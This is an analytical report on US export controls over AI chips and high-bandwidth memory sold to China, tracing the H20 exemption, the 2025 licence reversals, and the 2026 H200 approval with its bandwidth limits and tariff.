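Each of the original H20's six HBM stacks supplies about 667 GB/s of the chip's 4.0 TB/s. A stack with that bandwidth would have to cover 333 square millimetres to fall to the threshold of 2 GB/s per square millimetre, but HBM stacks are far smaller. At roughly 110 square millimetres, a common estimate for HBM3, the density is about 6, three times the threshold. The stack is also too dense in bandwidth for the licence exception, which would require an area of more than 202 square millimetres.

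Six of these stacks on an H20 fall outside the memory rule because the H20 is mainly a processor. The table shows how the two rules together treated the memory from December 2024 until April 2025.

| What the Chinese company buys | Memory bandwidth | Scores that decide the case | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| One loose HBM3 stack | 667 GB/s | Memory bandwidth density of about 6 | Presumption of denial |
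| An H20 with six stacks | 4,000 GB/s | TPP 2,368, performance density 2.9 | No licence needed |
| An H100 with five stacks | 3,350 GB/s | TPP 15,832, performance density 19.4 | Presumption of denial |

"No licence needed" refers to the chip itself. BIS restricts sales to particular companies and to military users under separate rules.

Deleting the exemption might not have caught the H20 either. For a stack inside a package, the rule divides the bandwidth by the area of the whole package. At the H20's 4,000 GB/s, a package of 2,000 square millimetres or more would be at or below the threshold. The H20's processor and six stacks take up nearly 1,500 square millimetres, and with the gaps between them and the surrounding base, the full package could well exceed 2,000. A density measure works for loose stacks, but BIS needed a different measure for finished processors, and in January 2026 it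 used total bandwidth.

### Why BIS left mounted memory out

BIS explained that its concern was with HBM exported as a product in its own right. It wrote that once a manufacturer has built the memory into another product, the controls on that product "are sufficient to address the export control concerns".

The H100 has more than three times the computing power at which a chip needs a licence, so its memory needs no separate rule. That reasoning does not apply to the H20. Only the 2023 thresholds could have restricted its memory, but they do not measure memory, and Nvidia had designed the chip to stay under them.

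BIS knew that some processors with HBM would escape the controls. It wrote that such chips "may be controlled", depending on their TPP and performance density, and that a processor eligible for the notification route stays eligible if it contains HBM. Chips with more computing power than the H20 could therefore go to China with their HBM after a 25-day review. The H20 had probably been in production for about a year when BIS wrote this. The exemption does not look like an oversight, though BIS may have underestimated how useful a chip with little computing power and a lot of memory would be.

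The exemption fits the goal of slowing China's chipmakers because the H20 does not supply them with separate HBM stacks, unless the stacks are salvaged from it. A rule covering every product with HBM would also have restricted goods that BIS did not want to control, such as some consumer electronics that it said pose no concern for advanced AI. According to AI Frontiers, the first product with HBM was a 2015 AMD graphics chip used mainly for video games.

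However, BIS also controlled HBM because of its role in AI. It described the memory as critical to both training and inference at scale, and warned that advanced AI could help China with military and intelligence work, cyberattacks and mass surveillance. Memory already mounted on a processor is more useful for those purposes than memory sold separately. The exemption for mounted memory does not undermine the goal of holding back Chinese chipmakers, but it does little to limit the computing available to Chinese AI companies.

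### What critics read into the gap

Somala, who used to work for the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, calls the sale of these chips "the H20 loophole". He argues that US policy restricted training hardware on the assumption that training large models was the main source of progress in AI. He thinks inference now drives progress as well, through models that reason at length before answering, agents that work for long periods, and AI systems that do research. BIS's explanation of the 2023 thresholds supports his account of the policy. His claim about inference is a forecast about where progress comes from, and the thresholds alone can't show whether it is right.

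Somala also argues for acting early. Export controls usually take one or two years to have their full effect because companies keep using the chips they already own. He expects the delay to be longer for inference, because a chip that is too slow to train new models can still run them well. Every H20 sold before a ban would weaken the ban for years.

Somala also gives a reason to expect less from a ban. China has large stocks of older Nvidia chips and a growing supply of its own, and he thinks both are good enough for much inference work. He concedes that China's capacity would keep growing under tighter restrictions. Banning the H20 would slow that growth, but he does not estimate by how much.

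A February 2026 AI Frontiers article on gaps in the HBM controls criticises a different effect of the same exemption. It argues that limiting loose stacks but not mounted ones gives companies a reason to disguise memory as processors and remove it in China. It recommends that BIS warn chipmakers about orders in which the memory is easy to detach. That would not affect the H20, because its buyers want the memory to stay attached.

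The article's discussion of the later H200 decision also gives an argument for selling the processors while withholding loose HBM stacks. Chinese companies that can buy American chips may be less interested in Huawei's, and strict limits on loose HBM keep Huawei from making enough chips to compete. On this view, the exemption makes the policy work. The argument depends on Chinese companies buying Nvidia's chips instead of Huawei's. If they buy every chip they can get from both, the sales add to China's total supply.

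### AMD's MI308

The memory rule exempts AMD's MI308 for the same reason as the H20. The MI308 is a cut-down version of the MI300, a data-centre processor that also has HBM mounted beside it. Only the MI308's computing power and performance density could have brought it under export controls.

Tom's Hardware reports that US authorities restricted the MI308 and the H20 together in April 2025, under unpublished rules. This implies AMD had been free to sell the MI308 until then, at least after notifying BIS. AMD wrote down about $800 million of inventory, so it had evidently invested heavily in the Chinese market.

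How closely AMD followed Nvidia's design is less clear, because the specifications of AMD's China chip remain unconfirmed. The MI325X, a later chip in the same family, has a TPP of 20,918 and would have to lose almost nine-tenths of its computing power to get below 2,400. AMD could also have kept the TPP just under 4,800, with a low enough performance density, and used the notification route. Either way, it had no regulatory reason to reduce the memory.

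## The 2025 reversals on H20 licences

In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence for H20 sales to China, and in July it promised to grant Nvidia licences. It published no rule for either step. In August it licensed sales to some of Nvidia's Chinese customers and asked for 15% of the revenue. Nvidia sold about $60 million of H20s under those licences, compared with $4.6 billion in the ten weeks before the April requirement.

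### The April notice

On 9 April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China, Hong Kong, Macau and other countries under US arms embargoes. On 14 April it added that the requirement would last indefinitely. Nvidia disclosed the requirement the next day in its *Form 8-K* (2025), the report an American company files with the securities regulator after an important event. The requirement covered the H20 and any other chip "achieving the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof". It also applied to exports to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in those countries, so a Chinese firm could not avoid it by taking delivery through a foreign subsidiary.

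Nvidia wrote only that the government had "informed" it, without naming the document. This was probably an "is-informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell a particular company that a particular export needs a licence. BIS can put such a letter into effect at once, without publishing its terms or asking for public comment. *The H20 Problem*, a report from the think tank Institute for Progress published shortly before Nvidia's disclosure, recommended sending Nvidia such a letter. The think tank later added a note that this was no longer necessary.

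The government's stated reason was the risk that Chinese buyers would use the chips in a supercomputer or divert them to one. American rules restrict exports for Chinese supercomputers even when each chip is weak enough to sell freely, because a buyer can connect thousands of them. According to the Institute for Progress, the government told Nvidia that H20 exports violate those restrictions, but Nvidia mentioned only the risk, not a violation.

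A letter binds only the company that receives it, so the government had to deal with other chipmakers separately. AMD disclosed that the requirement covered its MI308. According to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia, AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China* (2025), AMD expected to apply for licences but could not be sure of getting them. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's H20 follow-up in China won't be based on Hopper, says Jensen* describes the policy for both the H20 and the MI308 as a presumption of denial, and most press reports called it a ban.

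### The bandwidth limits

Nvidia's filing contains no numbers. On a literal reading, a chip would need a licence only if it matched the H20's own 4,000 GB/s of memory bandwidth. The limits that Intel passed on to its Chinese customers were much lower. TrendForce, a market research firm, relayed press reports that Intel had told clients it needed a licence for any AI chip that reached one of these levels:

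- 1,400 GB/s of total DRAM bandwidth
- 1,100 GB/s of input/output bandwidth, the speed of its links to other chips
- 1,700 GB/s for the two combined

The Asia Business Daily's *NVIDIA and AMD Followed by Intel... US Expands Export Controls on China* gives the same three figures and traces them to an email from Intel.

The RTX6000D, a chip Nvidia designed afterwards for China, is the best evidence that the company faced the same limits. Its memory bandwidth is 1,398 GB/s, and CP24's *Nvidia’s new RTX6000D chip for China finds little favor with major firms* (2025) puts the April threshold at 1.4 TB/s. An early estimate by the investment bank Jefferies was higher, at 1.7 to 1.8 TB/s, but it may have described the combined limit.

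The H20 has nearly three times the permitted memory bandwidth, so it would have needed a licence even with no links to other chips. The combined limit of 1,700 GB/s for memory and links mattered more for its successors. A chip with 1,398 GB/s of memory bandwidth reaches that limit with about 300 GB/s of links. It can still run a model that fits on one or a few chips, but it is poorly suited to the large clusters the government said it was worried about.

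The April 2025 notice was the first American control on processors to count memory bandwidth. Under it, a chip with little computing power needed a licence because of its memory alone. The December 2024 memory rule had exempted the H20's stacks, and it measured bandwidth per unit of area, whereas the April limits used a processor's total. Nvidia's *Quarterly Report on Form 10-Q* for the period to 27 April lists memory bandwidth with TPP, performance density and interconnect bandwidth among the measures used in the China controls.

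### What the notice cost Nvidia

In its 15 April filing, Nvidia said it expected charges of up to about $5.5 billion for H20 inventory, orders it had already placed with suppliers, and related reserves. The final charge was $4.5 billion, lower than expected because Nvidia could reuse some of the materials. The charge still cut its adjusted gross margin for the quarter from 71.3% to 61.0%.

The charge covers chips and parts that Nvidia had bought or ordered and no longer expected to sell. It excludes lost revenue, which Nvidia (2025) reported separately in its May results. The company had been unable to ship $2.5 billion of H20s in the quarter that ended on 27 April and expected to lose about $8.0 billion more in the next one, a total of about $10.5 billion in less than four months. Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, put the loss at $15 billion in a May podcast interview, presumably over a longer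 period. Adding the charge to the lost revenue would overstate the damage, since Nvidia would have used much of the same stock to make those sales.

Huang called the stock "inventory that cannot be sold or repurposed", according to The Decoder's *Nvidia posts record sales but China sanctions take a multibillion dollar toll*. But Nvidia sold some H20s outside China in the following quarter, which improved its results by $180 million. That was small compared with the original charge, probably because few buyers who could get an H100 or a Blackwell chip wanted an H20.

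### A China chip without HBM

Nvidia first considered a weaker H20 but gave up on it. Huang said the company could not reduce Hopper any further and still comply. The reason is the H20's memory, whose six stacks appear to supply about 667 GB/s and 16 GB each. Two stacks would give 1,333 GB/s, and a third would put the chip well over the 1,400 GB/s limit. A two-stack Hopper chip would have had 32 GB, less than half of what a 70 GB model needs. Nvidia could instead have kept all six stacks and slowed them to about a third of their speed, but customers would have paid for expensive memory and received little of its benefit.

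GDDR7, an ordinary graphics memory, can reach 1.4 TB/s at a lower cost than HBM. It sits on the circuit board around the processor, so it does not need the advanced packaging that HBM requires. In May, Mo and Potkin (2025) reported in *Nvidia to launch cheaper Blackwell AI chip for China* that Nvidia planned a GDDR7 chip from the newer Blackwell generation, priced at $6,500 to $8,000. In July Nvidia announced a "fully compliant" chip for China, presumably the same one, and in September Nvidia began shipping the RTX6000D.

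| | H20 | RTX6000D |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | Hopper | Blackwell |
| Memory type | HBM3 | GDDR7 |
| Memory bandwidth | 4,000 GB/s | 1,398 GB/s |
| Reported price | $10,000–12,000 | about $7,000 |
| Bandwidth per $1,000 | 333–400 GB/s | 200 GB/s |
| Bandwidth limit for one user, 70 GB model | 57 tokens/s | 20 tokens/s |

The last row uses the formula from the earlier worked example and assumes the model fits in the chip's memory. The RTX6000D is much worse value for decode than the H20, with about a third of the bandwidth for roughly two-thirds of the price.

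Large Chinese technology firms thought the RTX6000D, which Nvidia designed mainly for inference, was expensive for what it did, two people familiar with procurement told Reuters. In tests it was slower than Nvidia's RTX5090, which US rules bar from China but grey-market dealers sold there for less than half the RTX6000D's price. JPMorgan had expected Nvidia to make about 1.5 million RTX6000Ds in the second half of the year. Within days of the first shipments, China's internet regulator told companies to cancel their orders, according to Bloomberg's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025).

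The April limits led Nvidia to design a China chip without HBM, which the December 2024 memory rule had not done. Nvidia also worked on the B30A, another Blackwell chip, which would include HBM and was supposed to perform up to six times as well as the H20 at twice the price. Selling it in China depended on Washington relaxing its policy, and in September Chinese firms were still hoping for approval.

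### The July assurance

On 14 July Nvidia announced on its blog that it would resume H20 sales to China, writing that the US government had "assured Nvidia that licenses will be granted" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). Huang, who was in Beijing, told reporters that the government had approved "filing licenses", though a company can always file an application. Nvidia had been promised licences, but the April requirement stayed in force and each sale still needed one.

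Nvidia told investors on 27 August that the US government had begun reviewing licence applications in late July and had since approved a small number of customers, according to a transcript published by AlphaStreet. Nvidia had not yet shipped any H20s under those approvals.

Officials defended the reversal on television the day after Nvidia's announcement. *Lutnick* (Rabello, 2025) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the H20 roughly America's "fourth best" chip. He wanted to sell China enough that its developers "get addicted to the American technology stack". The idea is that programmers who build on Nvidia's software will find it hard to switch to Huawei, and that Chinese companies will keep buying American chips as long as those chips stay a step ahead of Chinese ones.

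David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, made a similar case about competition. He called the H20 a "deprecated chip" and wanted American companies to take market share from Huawei, but said the United States should not sell China its best and latest chips (Lowe, 2025, *US Shouldn’t Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says*).

Lutnick also linked the renewed sales to a deal over rare-earth magnets, according to Newsio's *Commerce Secretary Lutnick says China is only getting Nvidia's 4th best AI* (2025). China dominates the supply of these magnets, which manufacturers use in electric motors and other products. If the H20 was part of that bargain, its technical merits may have mattered less to the decision than the interviews suggest.

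"Fourth best" and "deprecated" describe the H20's age and computing power reasonably well but describe its memory poorly, since that memory is faster than the H100's and was the feature that the April notice had singled out.

### The 15% arrangement

In August the Trump administration announced plans to let Nvidia and AMD sell certain AI chips to approved Chinese buyers in return for 15% of the proceeds. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's chief financial officer, told investors later that month that the government had not published a regulation requiring the payment, as Fortune (2025) reported. Nvidia left the H20 out of its sales forecast but estimated that it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion worth in the quarter if "geopolitical" issues were resolved. The government's share would have been $300 million to $750 million.

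A 15% government share would come to between $1,500 and $1,800 per chip at the H20's reported price. Nvidia warned shareholders that it might be unable to pass the cost on to customers. Nvidia's later *Notes to Condensed Consolidated Financial Statements* put the government's expected share at "15% or more", so the rate was also uncertain.

The missing regulation also delayed sales. Shipments had not started by mid-September, a month after the announcement. CP24 reported several reasons, including revenue-share issues that Nvidia needed to settle. At the time, Beijing was questioning Chinese companies about their H20 purchases.

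### Objections in Congress and legal doubts

In a July letter to the Commerce Department, Democrats on the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025) criticized the administration's change of reasons. They quoted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's remark that Huawei and other Chinese manufacturers already had an equivalent chip. If that was true, they argued, the administration had misled the public about its purpose either in April or in July.

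A licence requirement lets BIS screen buyers, so the administration could consistently have treated the H20 as dangerous in a supercomputer and approved sales to companies unlikely to build one. But Lutnick and Sacks defended the sales mainly with arguments about market share and dependence on American technology, which would apply to almost any buyer. Bessent's claim is also doubtful when it comes to memory, because Huawei could match or beat the H20's computing power but depended on a limited stockpile of foreign HBM.

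In a letter to Lutnick on 25 August, John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), objected to Lutnick's standard of choosing chips by their rank among American products. A "fourth best" chip gets better each time Nvidia releases a new one, whether or not China's own chips have improved. The committee proposed a "rolling technical threshold", under which the United States would sell only chips slightly better than the most advanced ones China can make in commercially relevant numbers. It also proposed limiting China's total computing power to 10% of America's.

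Moolenaar's committee accepted much of Lutnick's reasoning, because it also wanted Chinese companies to keep depending on American hardware. The two sides disagreed about how good the chips had to be to maintain that dependence. Whether the H20 was acceptable would depend on which specification the government compared. It would easily pass a test of computing power, because it has far less than Huawei's leading chips, but a test of memory would be harder to pass because China is short of HBM.

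The 15% payment raised a separate legal problem because the government expects it in exchange for a licence, which makes it look a lot like a licence fee or an export tax. The Export Control Reform Act, under which BIS issues licences, bars the government from charging a fee for submitting, processing or considering an application. The US Constitution forbids taxes on goods exported from any state.

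The government could argue that the revenue share the companies had agreed to was neither a fee nor a tax. It could also point out that TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, so an H20 bound for China may never leave from an American state. That might answer the constitutional objection, but it would not get around the ban on licence fees. Without a regulation requiring the payment, a court would have had little to review. Nvidia listed litigation among the risks if the government wrote the payment into a rule.

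### The H20's status at the end of 2025

At the end of 2025 the H20 still needed a licence for China. Nvidia held licences to ship certain versions to certain customers but had barely used them. Sales under the August licences had reached about $50 million when it reported on the quarter to 26 October. Nvidia's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations* for the year to 25 January 2026 gives the total as about $60 million, 15% of which would be $9 million.

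In its autumn report, Nvidia wrote that it could not supply a competitive data-centre product that both the American and Chinese governments would approve. It had previously blamed only Washington.

No published rule had replaced the April notice. In May 2025 the government announced that it would rescind and replace the AI Diffusion rule, a January 2025 regulation that would have required licences for advanced AI chips worldwide. In the autumn Nvidia still described the replacement's scope and timing as uncertain, and its filings still attributed the H20 licence requirement to the April notice.

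In January 2026 BIS published its first limit on a processor's total memory bandwidth. The limit is 6,500 GB/s, more than four times the reported April limit. It only helps determine how BIS reviews a licence application, whereas the April limit determined whether a chip needed a licence.

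## The H200 approval and its memory limit

In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with 25% going to the US government. BIS wrote the policy into its regulations in January 2026, and a tariff order the next day set up the payment. Under the rule, a chip qualifies for case-by-case review only if its computing power and memory bandwidth are below set limits, but there is no limit on memory capacity. The H200 and AMD's MI325X are below both limits.

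### The December announcement

Trump (2025) announced the decision on Truth Social on 8 December. He wrote that approved buyers in China and elsewhere could buy the H200 on terms that protected national security, and that President Xi Jinping had responded positively. He also accused the Biden administration of forcing American companies to spend billions on "degraded" products that nobody wanted.

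The H20 is the obvious example of a degraded product, though Nvidia sold billions of dollars' worth of it before the April 2025 licence requirement.

Trump and his advisers had debated H200 exports for weeks, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Wins Trump's Approval to Sell H200 AI Chips in China* (2025). Reuters' *US to allow Nvidia H200 chip shipments to China, Trump says* (2025) reported that Trump's decision to allow them appeared to settle whether American chipmakers should keep their lead by selling to China or by withholding their chips. But Beijing had told companies not to use American technology, so it was unclear whether the approval would lead to any sales.

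The H200 stayed under a presumption of denial until BIS changed its regulations. In its 13 January press release, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), BIS presented the change as a result of Trump's announcement. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) wrote that the rule essentially codifies his social media statements. The rule took effect on 15 January without a public comment period, which the Export Control Reform Act allows BIS to skip.

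The administration can also loosen the rule just as quickly. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), an analysis from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), calls the rule a statement of current policy rather than a hard constraint, because officials can rewrite it at any time and can approve chips above its limits.

### The two limits

A chip needs a TPP below 21,000 and total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The last column of the table uses the earlier example of one user running a 70 GB model, where memory bandwidth sets the maximum speed.

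| | TPP | Total DRAM bandwidth | Memory capacity | Maximum speed for one user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit for case-by-case review | 21,000 | 6,500 GB/s | none | 93 tokens/s |
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 GB/s | 96 GB | 57 tokens/s |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 GB/s | 141 GB | 69 tokens/s |
| AMD MI325X | 20,918 | 6,000 GB/s | 256 GB | 86 tokens/s |
| Reported April 2025 licence trigger | none | 1,400 GB/s | none | 20 tokens/s |

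The H200 reaches about three-quarters of both the bandwidth limit and the TPP limit. AMD's MI325X reaches 92% of the bandwidth limit and 99.6% of the TPP limit. BIS did not explain how it chose the limits, but it probably set the TPP limit to fit AMD's chip.

A chip must meet both conditions to qualify. *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China*, McGuire's early analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, another think tank, mistakenly joins the two limits with "or". With "or", a chip with modest computing power could qualify with memory of any speed.

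The memory limit probably excluded few chips that were on sale in January 2026. Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell chip, exceeds it with 8,000 GB/s of memory bandwidth, but the leading Blackwell chips also have far too much computing power to qualify. The limit matters more for chips that nobody had built yet, such as a processor with the H200's computing power and much faster memory, which would be very good at decode.

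BIS's definition of total DRAM bandwidth includes both HBM inside the package and ordinary graphics memory on the circuit board, so a chipmaker cannot get under the limit by moving some of the memory outside the package. The definition excludes memory that a chip reaches through its links to other chips, as long as the applicant counts that traffic as interconnect bandwidth.

BIS asks applicants to report interconnect bandwidth but does not limit it. The reported April 2025 limits covered interconnects as well as memory, because the government worried about supercomputers. In January 2026 BIS also extended case-by-case review to the part of its regulations that covers supercomputers and other sensitive uses.

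Applicants must also state the chip's "copackaged DRAM capacity", the amount of memory mounted beside the processor, but no amount disqualifies a chip. In the worked example, an MI325X can hold 138 conversations of 8,192 tokens in memory at once, compared with 52 for an H200.

A chipmaker could therefore put more memory on an approved model without crossing either limit, as Nvidia did when it raised the H20's memory from 96 GB to 141 GB. The applicant would have to explain any change in specifications since the model's launch, and BIS could refuse the licence on that basis.

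### The limit compared with April 2025

The January limit is 4.6 times the reported April trigger, and the H200's bandwidth is 3.4 times that trigger. The H200 already needed a licence because of its computing power, so in January BIS used bandwidth only to decide which of the stronger chips qualified for a more favourable review.

The H20 is slower than the H200 in both computing and memory, yet it seems to fall outside the new policy because Nvidia did not sell it in the United States. BIS states that condition only in the rule's introductory text, but the regulation itself caps a chip's sales to China at 50% of its American sales, which has much the same effect. This fits Trump's complaint about degraded products, because Nvidia gains nothing under the rule by designing one for China.

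Estimates of how far BIS loosened its policy depend on the starting point. McGuire puts the new limit at 13 times the computing power that BIS previously permitted. This matches the ratio of the new TPP limit, 21,000, to 1,600, the lowest TPP at which the 2023 thresholds can apply to a data-centre chip. Compared with the H20, which Nvidia had actually sold, the TPP limit is about nine times as high, but the memory limit is only 1.6 times as high.

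### What the applicant must promise

The Bureau of Industry and Security requires the exporter to certify that sales to China will not delay any American customer's order for any of the exporter's advanced chips, or divert processor manufacturing capacity from American customers.

The shortage of HBM makes it hard to keep the promise that H200 sales to China won't delay American orders. According to CNAS, SK Hynix had sold all of its HBM through 2026, and Micron, whose output was also fully committed, could meet only 50% to 66% of its main customers' demand. Each H200 made for China uses HBM that could have gone into another AI chip. The certification mentions foundry capacity but not memory, so under its terms an HBM shortage matters only if it delays an American order.

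McGuire thinks an honest reading of the supply condition would block most or all exports, while a loose reading would protect nothing. He expects the Commerce Department to find it very hard to prove that an exporter knowingly made a false certification. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* (2026) argues that there is a partial check, because an American customer whose order arrives late has a reason to complain to BIS, though it would have to link the delay to exports. Foundries have no such reason to report how they divide their capacity.

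Sales of a product to China may not exceed 50% of what American customers have received for use in the United States since the product's launch. BIS measures this limit in units in the rule's introduction and in total TPP in the regulation itself, but the two measures give the same result for a single model.

CNAS estimates that Nvidia had sold two million H200s, 85% of them to American customers:

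2,000,000 × 0.85 × 0.5 = 850,000

McGuire gets about one million by assuming that all two million went to American customers. The cap will probably grow slowly, because American buyers had largely moved on to newer chips. IAPS expects the combined cap for the H200 and MI325X, about 900,000 H200-equivalents, to rise by 150,000 a quarter at first and then level off.

CNAS estimates that China will produce computing power equivalent to 390,000 H200s in 2026, less than half of the 850,000-chip cap. At 141 GB each, 850,000 H200s contain about 120 million GB of HBM. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 750,000 chips with HBM in 2026. Even if each had 128 GB, they would contain 96 million GB. Nvidia could therefore legally supply more HBM in H200s than Huawei is likely to put in all its chips that year.

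The licences BIS granted fit within the cap. Reuters' *US clears Nvidia H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026) reported in May that around ten companies could buy up to 75,000 chips each, or about 750,000 in total.

The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military, military-intelligence, nuclear, missile, or chemical or biological weapons use. It must describe how the buyer will physically secure the chips and screen its own customers. It must list any of the buyer's customers that will rent the chips remotely and are in China, Russia or six other places, or have parent companies there. A buyer that rents out its chips may not transfer model weights trained on them to anyone not named in the licence without BIS's permission.

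These conditions mainly concern who controls the chips, who rents them and who receives models trained on them. BIS does not mention people who use a chatbot running on the chips, and does not limit how much inference a buyer may do for its own products.

Enforcement inside China is the weakest part of the approval. CNAS argues that companies such as Alibaba will not report customers when the Communist Party tells them not to, and that Chinese law requires companies to assist the military and security services. McGuire points out that the US Defense Department lists Tencent, a likely buyer, as a Chinese military company. IAPS adds that BIS cannot switch off an H200 remotely, and that a company able to buy hundreds of thousands of chips in one transaction has little to fear from being barred from later purchases. The limit of 75,000 chips per buyer weakens the argument about later purchases,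 since a large company would probably want more. CNAS suggests that BIS require technology that reports a chip's location, which would help catch chips that are moved but would not reveal who uses them remotely.

Before export, an independent laboratory with headquarters in the United States and no financial stake in the sale must test the chips there. It can test a sample from each batch and must confirm that computing power, memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and memory capacity do not exceed the figures in the application. This is the easiest condition to verify, because the laboratory can measure all four before the chips leave American control.

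Case-by-case review applies only to exports from the United States to users located in China or Macau. According to the law firm Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026), BIS still presumes denial if a company ships the same chips to China from another country or sells them to Chinese companies' data centres abroad. McGuire says this keeps Chinese cloud companies from using the chips to compete with American ones overseas, but has the drawback of ensuring that every chip is used inside China.

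BIS added a further restriction in November 2026. According to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), an interim rule requires a licence for advanced chips bound for any data centre worldwide that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing (about 760 H200s) to companies from China and other restricted countries.

### How a tariff collects the 25%

Trump imposed the 25% through a proclamation on 14 January, separate from the BIS rule, which does not mention it. The proclamation, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (White House, 2026), puts a 25% tariff on certain chips entering the United States.

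TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan. The testing condition requires Nvidia to bring the chips to the United States before sending them to China, TrendForce reported, citing Reuters. Nvidia owes the 25% tariff when the chips arrive there. Importers can often reclaim a tariff when they re-export the goods, a refund called drawback, but the proclamation rules that out.

The proclamation exempts chips for American data centres, repairs, research, startups, public agencies and several other domestic uses. Will Scharf, the White House staff secretary, said the duty would apply to chips "transshipped through the United States to other foreign countries", as quoted in Transport Topics' *Trump Backs Nvidia Deal With China, Adds Chip Tariff*. The official justification is that dependence on imported chips threatens national security, which is an odd reason to tax mainly chips that are re-exported.

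The tariff order also defines chips by memory bandwidth. A chip, or a product containing one, is taxable only if the chip falls within both ranges in one row.

| TPP | Total DRAM bandwidth | Chip in this range |
|---|---|---|
| 14,000 to 17,500 | 4,500 to 5,000 GB/s | Nvidia H200 |
| 20,800 to 21,100 | 5,800 to 6,200 GB/s | AMD MI325X |

The H100 falls within both of BIS's limits and has the same TPP as the H200, but its memory bandwidth of 3,350 GB/s is outside the tariff's range, so Nvidia would owe no tariff on it. CNAS and IAPS infer that the administration will approve only the H200 and MI325X, because it collects nothing on the others. CNAS estimates that if the administration approved every eligible chip, China could buy the equivalent of 2.3 million H200s instead of about 900,000.

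This arrangement is on firmer legal ground than the 15% revenue share of August 2025, because a tariff on imports is formally neither an export tax nor a licence fee. IAPS still doubts that a court would accept it, because federal courts have resisted novel uses of tariff powers. Nvidia and AMD have the most direct reason to sue, but they also benefit from the sales.

IAPS estimates that the federal government would collect at most about $6.75 billion, which implies roughly $27 billion in sales, or 900,000 chips at $30,000 each. The $6.75 billion would add 0.13% to annual federal tax revenue.

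### The chip Trump refused

Trump approved the H200 but declined to sell China the B30A, the reduced Blackwell chip that Nvidia had developed for that market. According to McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, the H200 has more than six times the H20's processing power and 20% more memory bandwidth than the B30A. That would put the B30A's bandwidth at about 4,000 GB/s, the same as the original H20's.

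Memory bandwidth cannot have been the reason for the refusal, since the B30A would be well within the January limit. In the worked example, it would also be slower than the H200 at decode for a single user, at about 57 tokens a second compared with 69. McGuire writes that the H200 is the better chip "by one metric", which implies that the B30A leads in processing power. It is hard to tell by how much. The press reports of up to six times the H20's performance would put the B30A slightly behind the H200, at 6.7 times. But Blackwell chips, unlike the H200, can natively calculate with 4-bit numbers, which makes inference more efficient.

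Trump seems to have judged the chips by generation. When he signed the tariff order, he named Blackwell and Rubin as "the two top", according to Transport Topics, and called the chip he was allowing very good. Lutnick had defended the H20 similarly in July 2025. Kommersant's *Трамп* (2026) reported that Trump had earlier been open to selling Blackwell chips to China once they were outdated. On 29 November 2026, after Nvidia had stopped shipping H200s to China, he said China should not have Blackwell chips. He added that two new Nvidia products would make Blackwell obsolete, but Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Blackwell for China* (2026) noted that he did not name them and that no export rule followed.

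McGuire worries that BIS could extend the January rule's formula to newer chips. He estimates that if BIS applied the 50% cap to Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell product, China could buy 2.5 million of them. That would increase the computing power China installs in 2027 by more than 1,000% over what its own chips could provide.

### The government's reasons and the January hearing

Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce who runs BIS, said in the agency's press release that controls should "evolve with changes in technology" and that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem". According to *엔비디아 H200 중국 출하 시작…미 정부 “매우 적은 양”* in the South Korean newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun, the government argued that the sales would raise the market share of American chips, keep buyers dependent on them and preserve the American technological lead.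 Critics in Washington suspected that the administration was using the chips as leverage in trade talks.

The argument about market share is strongest if Huawei can soon replace Nvidia, but McGuire argues that it cannot. Huawei's published plans include no chip with more computing power or memory bandwidth than the H200 until the Ascend 960, due at the end of 2027. McGuire also estimates that Huawei will make one million AI chips in 2026, or two million on aggressive assumptions, and that even two million would provide only about 4% of Nvidia's total computing power. Epoch AI later estimated that Huawei would make 1.5 million. If these estimates are right, Chinese companies need Nvidia's chips whether or not Washington tries to keep them dependent. The long-term worry remains that a shortage of American chips gives Chinese companies a reason to pay for Huawei's improvement.

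On 14 January, the day after BIS announced the rule, the House Foreign Affairs Committee held a hearing on AI competition with China. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, called the H200 sales a "wrong path" that would "supercharge" China's military modernisation, according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026). Lawmakers also criticised the decision, and the White House's top technology adviser defended it.

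Oren Cass, chief economist of the think tank American Compass, opened by telling the committee that denying adversaries advanced AI computing was a matter of national security, then revealed that he had copied the passage from the Trump administration. The passage contradicts the H200 approval, but that does not show which position is correct. The administration could reply that an older chip, sold in limited numbers, is not the advanced computing it meant. Pottinger's military argument depends more on the buyer conditions, since BIS bars military use and the critics' main complaint is that it cannot enforce the ban.

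BIS's handling of the applications also drew criticism. The Information reported in *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* that, according to three people with knowledge of the matter, Kessler had pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals. Case-by-case review protects against risky sales only if officials have time to examine each application.

In 2025, David Sacks had defended a policy of competing with Huawei in China while holding back the best American chips. Selling the H200 fitted that policy, but it required willing buyers there. *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) notes that by the day BIS announced the rule, Sacks was saying that China was "rejecting" the H200.

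## How much memory reached China

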